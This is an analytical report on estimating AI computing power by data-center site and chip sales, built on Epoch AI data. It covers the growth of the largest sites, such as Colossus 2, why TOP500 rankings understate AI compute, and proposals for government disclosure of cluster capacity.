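Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue through October 2025 to the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200. At an average price of about $29,000, that is 4.3 million chips. Its model estimates 2.54 million chips for the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed totals of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips for the same period, excluding China. The high Hopper estimate partly offsets the low Blackwell one, so the model's total in H100 equivalents is about 7% below Huang's. This is a strong check for the largest supplier, though Nvidia is also the easiest to estimate.

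Google does not sell most of its TPUs, but it buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which publishes its own AI revenue. To estimate the number of TPUs, Epoch AI estimates Google's share of that revenue and divides it by a price per chip, which it calculates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. One revision in Epoch AI's *Changelog* raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% but their computing power by 36%, because the new model assumed an earlier switch to faster chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates. Its least certain figures are for Amazon, where it relies on a company disclosure, sparse analyst reports and what it knows about Amazon's data centers. For most manufacturers and periods, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals whose upper end is about twice the lower end.

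Comparing the site database with total chip sales gives an estimate of the database's coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put coverage at about 15% at the launch in November 2025. By the end of March 2026 it was 26%, with 5.2 million H100e in the database and 20.2 million sold through 2025. Epoch AI estimated that coverage reached 44% in September and 46% on December 3, far above the 10–20% of the older GPU Clusters dataset. But the 90% interval for the December figure runs from 30% to 79%, so the world's AI computing power could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database lists.

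Part of the uncertainty comes from the delay between delivery and use, which the March calculation assumed was three months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grows at about the same rate, each extra quarter of delay cuts the amount in operation by a fifth. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than any single site contains.

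Sales figures cannot show which chips are switched on. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that suppliers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The chips may take weeks or months more to reach a data center and start running. The figures also don't show which country the chips are in, since American companies build data centers abroad and Chinese companies rent computing power there. Epoch AI leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips, though it expects retirements to matter little because most of the total is recent.

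The two methods are not fully independent either. Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on its own analysis of the Colossus sites, and it uses its work on Amazon's data centers in the same way. It avoids using those counts to infer which chips a site contains, because that would be circular.

### The record for the largest site

Sites have overtaken one another often since August 2024. The first nine rows below come from Epoch AI's June 2026 data, and the last two from later estimates for Colossus 2:

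| Date | Largest known site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
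| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

A line fitted to the record holders up to June 2026 gives growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The later figures fit that trend, rising from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in December 2026, almost four doublings in 27 months. Epoch AI also randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors 1,000 times, and most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The trend could also be wrong if a very large site outside the United States has gone unnoticed.

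The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The rest of the growth in computing power, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more work per watt. The site with the most power capacity doesn't always have the most computing power. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, New Carlisle led with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, although Colossus 2 had about a third more computing power. A month later Colossus 2 led on both measures, with a capacity of 1,246 MW.

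### Forecasts and outcomes

Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, is a useful test because Epoch AI made a forecast with specific dates and the site later became well documented. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and to reach 1.4 million H100e during the year. The 550,000 Blackwell chips that xAI advertised would provide 1.4 million H100e.

In January 2026 Elon Musk said xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI replied that it could see only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for 550,000 chips even in winter, and moved its forecast for 1 GW to May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now estimates that the site had 278,000 H100e in January, a fifth of the advertised total. IT power was 490 MW in April and 946 MW by June 15. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the site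 passed 1 GW of facility power between those dates, two to four months later than originally forecast. It reached 1.4 million H100e by December, as predicted.

The June figure is unusually well supported. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed chip numbers and power in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing describes two groups of 110,000 chips and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI separately calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Those calculations confirm that the expansion could have been running by June, but not that every chip was in place.

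Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that four other sites would also pass 1 GW in 2026. Applying its default PUE to its later estimates of IT power gives these outcomes:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 760 MW in December |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 810 MW in December |
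| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late or smaller than expected, though some of the difference may reflect revised estimates rather than slow construction. Forecasts for later years are even less certain. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to take the record in late 2027 with 3.5 million H100e, but by the end of October it had cut the site's projected final size to 2.25 million.

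### Other efforts

The Federation of American Scientists, known for tracking nuclear arsenals with satellite images, has also used them to study AI data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells access to its Datacenter Industry Model, which is similar in scope to Epoch AI's database. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis tracked xAI's power supply through the accounts of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that provides gas turbines. It counted about 460 MW of turbines installed or under construction in 2025, and reported that Solaris expected more than 1.1 GW to be running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

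SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI sometimes disagree about which sites are largest, partly because they define a site differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis puts Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, at more than 1 GW, about half of it for AI. Epoch AI lists Google's Columbus and New Albany campuses separately and counts only their AI chips, so neither ranks among its five largest.

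## How large the gap is and what it means for tracking compute

Colossus 1 has no HPL score, but Microsoft's Eagle does, and the chips in the two machines do arithmetic at the same speed. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, has confirmed that Eagle earned its score with 14,400 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*. Eagle's score in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) is 0.5612 exaflop/s, which works out at 39 teraflop/s per chip (a teraflop/s is 10^12 operations per second). At that rate, the 200,000 chips that Colossus 1 had in March 2025 would score

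200,000 × 39 teraflop/s = 7.8 exaflop/s.

The projection for Colossus 1 assumes that its 200,000 chips work together as efficiently as Eagle's 14,400. This is optimistic, because communication between chips takes up more of the running time on a larger machine. But even at 30% of Eagle's speed per chip, Colossus 1 would beat LineShine, which leads the current list with 2.198 exaflop/s. All 500 machines on the list add up to about 20 exaflop/s, so including Colossus 1 at its projected speed would have raised the total by almost two-fifths.

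Microsoft's unlisted machines may matter just as much. In 2024, Russinovich said the company was installing the equivalent of five Eagles every month, which is 72,000 H100s, or 2.8 exaflop/s at Eagle's measured rate. If he was right, Microsoft was adding more performance each month than LineShine's entire score.

### The comparison at 64, 16 and 8 bits

The size of the gap depends on the number format, and the effect is very large for some machines. The table compares El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list, with the two Colossus sites. All figures are in exaflop/s.

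| | El Capitan | Colossus 1, March 2025 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL score, 64-bit | 1.8 | 7.8 (projected) | 2.8 (projected) |
| Peak, 64-bit | 2.8 | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Peak, 16-bit | 44 | 198 | 1,100 |
| Peak, 8-bit | 87 | 396 | 2,200 |

Colossus 1 is between 4.3 and 4.8 times as fast as El Capitan in every row. Pilz and colleagues estimate El Capitan's 16-bit speed at 22% of Colossus 1's. The ratio is the same at 8 bits because El Capitan's AMD chips and the H100 both run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. El Capitan is therefore equivalent to about 44,000 H100e.

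Colossus 2 is 25 times as fast as El Capitan in 8-bit arithmetic but less than twice as fast in 64-bit arithmetic. By December 2026 it had grown to 1,475,000 H100e, about 34 times El Capitan's total. But on the TOP500 benchmark, Colossus 2 as it stood in June would probably have scored far below the older and much smaller Colossus 1.

### AI chips that gave up 64-bit speed

Nvidia's data sheets for the H100, the GB200 rack, the GB300 rack and the eight-chip Rubin server explain the difference. These are the peak figures per chip, without sparsity:

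| Chip | 64-bit, teraflop/s | 8-bit, teraflop/s | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| B200, in a GB200 rack | 40 | 5,000 | 8 |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 1.4 | 5,000 | 8 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 33 | 17,500 | 22 |

The B300 has almost none of the B200's 64-bit speed, but it has 50% more memory and does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster. Nvidia presumably used the space on the chip for circuits that AI customers would use.

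Epoch AI estimates that in June 2026 Colossus 2 had 110,000 B200s and 330,000 B300s. The B200s contribute 4.4 exaflop/s to its 64-bit peak and the B300s less than 0.5. Eagle's 14,400 H100s have a data-sheet peak of 0.96 exaflop/s, about twice that of all the newer B300s in Colossus 2. The projected HPL score for Colossus 2 assumes that it would reach 58% of its data-sheet peak, as Eagle did. That assumption is generous because Colossus 2 has two kinds of chips, and the slower ones could delay the faster ones.

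A company that replaced all its H100s with B300s would more than double its computing power for AI but lose 98% of its 64-bit speed, so its HPL score would fall sharply. A low score from a big AI site may therefore mean only that its chips are new, whereas before the B300 it would have meant a problem with the run.

Rubin, the next generation, brings 64-bit speed back up to about half of the H100's. Nvidia also offers software that produces 64-bit results on circuits built for shorter numbers. It splits each long number into pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the products. Nvidia lists 200 teraflop/s per Rubin chip for matrix multiplication done this way, six times the chip's ordinary 64-bit rate.

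TOP500's ban on emulation with integers may not cover this software. Rubin can do only 250×10^12 8-bit integer operations per second, far too few to produce 200 teraflop/s of emulated arithmetic, so the software must use short floating-point numbers instead. The rules do not name that method, but they require double-precision (64-bit) operations, which probably excludes it. If TOP500 allowed it, scores for Rubin machines could rise severalfold on the same hardware.

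### Wrong growth rates and wrong rankings

Anyone using the TOP500 to track AI computing power would badly underestimate its growth. *Green HPC* (Benhari and colleagues, 2024) gives the top machine's long-run growth rate as 1.45× a year, which is probably too low. Growth has since slowed. Frontier led in 2023 with 1.194 exaflop/s, and LineShine's score three years later is 1.8 times as high, or growth of only about 1.2× a year. Epoch AI's record for the largest AI site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, which would multiply computing power by 36 over three years.

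The list is a better guide to energy efficiency. Figures from Benhari and colleagues imply that the most efficient listed machines improved by 1.31× a year from 2013 to 2023, almost the same as the 1.34× for leading AI supercomputers. Both kinds of machine used closely related chips, so their efficiency rose at similar rates even as their budgets diverged. The rates may not stay this close, because a chip like the B300 does far more AI work per watt than its predecessors but far less 64-bit work.

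The TOP500 is even less reliable for comparing countries. On the list, China's best machine is 22% faster than the best American one. But in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the American site Colossus 2 reached 1,112,000 H100e, more than eight times as much as the largest Chinese site, Alibaba's Zhangbei, which had 130,000. Huawei's Horinger, the best-documented Chinese site, had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in November, according to Epoch AI. These comparisons cover single sites rather than national totals. An unknown Chinese site could narrow the gap, but it would have to be larger than Colossus 2 to reverse it.

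The TOP500 has also understated China's position. In June 2021, Japan's Fugaku led the list and China had no machine in the top three. Pilz and colleagues name China's unlisted OceanLight as the leading AI supercomputer that month, with nearly three times Fugaku's 16-bit speed, though they were unsure whether its processors should count as AI chips.

TOP500's rules restrict the list to general-purpose systems that can solve a range of scientific problems, rather than trying to count AI machines, and its editors may reject a machine that doesn't qualify. The rules also limit the combined performance of machines at a manufacturer's own sites to 5% of the total performance it has installed everywhere. Google designs its TPUs and keeps most of them, so a strict reading of that limit could exclude most of Google's computing power even if the company wanted to take part.

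### The 2025 forecast for June 2026

Datasets made for AI can also fall behind. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected their growth rates forward to 2030 from Colossus 1, and forecast that the largest machine in June 2026 would be equivalent to 500,000 H100s (H100e). The record holder at the start of that month was Meta Prometheus, with 760,000 H100e, and by June 15 it was Colossus 2, with 1,112,000.

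The two measures differ, because the forecast compares chips at 16 bits and Epoch AI compares them at 8. For Colossus 2, this makes no difference. A B200 or B300 in these racks is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in both formats. The other parts of the forecast can be checked too:

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 5×10^20 | 1×10^21 | 1.1×10^21 |
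| AI chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | 440,000 |
| Facility power | 600 MW | 1 GW | about 1.3 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | about $25 billion |

The power figure in the last column is 946 MW of IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4, and the cost figure uses Epoch's standard rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. Colossus 2 was well ahead of the forecast on every line and about a year early on most.

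The forecast was probably too low because builders sped up, not because data were missing. Colossus 1 was well documented, and nobody has since found a larger machine from early 2025. The largest known site grew 5.6-fold in 15 months, while the trend of about 2.5× a year implied a little over threefold. Pilz and colleagues noted that growth rates for company machines alone would give higher forecasts, but even the highest of those rates, 3.0× a year, would have predicted only about 800,000 H100 equivalents.

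### What site estimates leave out

A correct chip count for every site would still not show who uses the chips. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. At the start of June 2026, Anthropic was also the only listed user of three Amazon sites: New Carlisle, the Madison Mega Site and Ridgeland. Together the four sites had about 1,350,000 H100e, far more than any single site at the time. A ranking by owner would credit all of this capacity to Amazon and SpaceX.

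Colossus 2 is harder to assign to a single developer. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users but doesn't say how much of it each one uses. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing describes agreements from May 2026 giving Anthropic access to both Colossus sites. A contract can transfer the use of hundreds of thousands of chips from one AI developer to another, and satellite images would not show the change.

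Sites also don't correspond well to training runs. Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them, so a large site may contain several separate machines. A training run can also extend over several sites. Data Center Richness treats Google's campuses around Omaha, including Council Bluffs across the river in Iowa, as one cluster, and those around Columbus, Ohio, as another. In the June 2026 data, Google's Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs sites add up to about 380,000 H100e, and its Columbus and New Albany sites to about 430,000, though none of the five sites had more than 220,000 on its own.

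Nvidia now sells network equipment for linking data centers, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push more companies towards training across multiple data centers. They suggest a company's total computing power may become a better measure than the power of its largest machine. That total is harder to find because it includes all the small sites that nobody has photographed.

These sites also use less than their full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Even a chip that draws full power spends part of its time waiting for data. Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40% of peak performance, so a run on 1,000,000 H100e would do about as much arithmetic as 400,000 H100s running at peak.

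For inference, which means running finished models for users, FLOP/s can be the wrong measure. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per conversation, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it must serve nearly 300 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With fewer, memory bandwidth limits the speed, and extra FLOP/s don't increase it. Long conversations make this worse, because the chip must also read stored data for each one. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after reading it.

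H100e doesn't account for memory bandwidth. It counts an H200 as one H100, though the H200 reads memory about 1.4 times as fast, and a Rubin chip as 8.8 H100s, though Rubin has only 6.6 times the bandwidth. Software and low-precision formats can also make a newer chip's advantage larger than H100e suggests. Nvidia cites a SemiAnalysis benchmark from April 2026 in which a million tokens cost $0.02 to produce on a B200 and $0.09 on an H100, a difference of about 4.5 times, while H100e counts a B200 as only 2.5 H100s. The two chips ran different software, and Nvidia had an interest in the comparison, but the result is still a reason not to treat H100e as a measure of how many users a site can serve.

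### What the law requires owners to disclose

Owners know most of what outsiders have to estimate, and a government could require them to report it. Pilz and colleagues propose that companies report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. They argue that governments once owned the leading machines and could see what was possible with them, but now that companies own them, officials may not know how much computing power their own country has.

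The United States briefly had a reporting requirement for large computing clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect each cluster's location and total computing power. It covered clusters in a single data center with a fast internal network and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had completed a rule for regular reports.

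The order did not specify a number format for its threshold, which equals about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits, both without sparsity. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 were therefore well above the threshold at 8 bits but just below it at 16 bits. The threshold also soon became outdated. Eagle, one of the largest known AI machines when Biden signed the order, was at less than a third of the threshold even at 8 bits, while Colossus 2 was at 22 times the threshold in June 2026.

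Three laws in force in late 2026 require related information, but none requires an owner to report how many AI chips a site contains. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive makes operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power report their installed power and energy use each year, but the EU publishes only aggregate figures from its database. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used to train each model, rather than the capacity of each site. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers safety plans and serious incidents.

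The most useful disclosures have come from laws with other purposes, such as air quality rules and rules on selling shares. These rules apply only in some circumstances, so a company that draws its power from the grid and has no plans to go public may reveal very little.

Companies could object that chip counts are trade secrets, because a competitor that knows when 200,000 new chips will start running can guess when a larger model might follow. Confidential reports to a government would address most of this objection, though the companies would have to trust officials to prevent leaks. A central register would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of the locations, but a list of which customers use which buildings would be new and sensitive.

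The cost of reporting is a weaker objection. Owners already keep records of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and they would not need to run a benchmark. Measured at 8-bit precision, about 30 American sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data exceeded the old threshold, and nearly all belonged to eight companies. The real number was higher because the database covered less than half of the world's AI computing power, but the group to regulate would still be small.

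A larger weakness of a rule that counts single sites is that companies could stay below the threshold by spreading their chips over several campuses. Requiring companies to report their totals would prevent this, and the totals could include rented chips as well as owned ones. The requirement would not apply to sites abroad, such as Horinger and Zhangbei. For those, Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments gather intelligence on computing capacity, which could also help them check whether other countries are complying with a future AI agreement.
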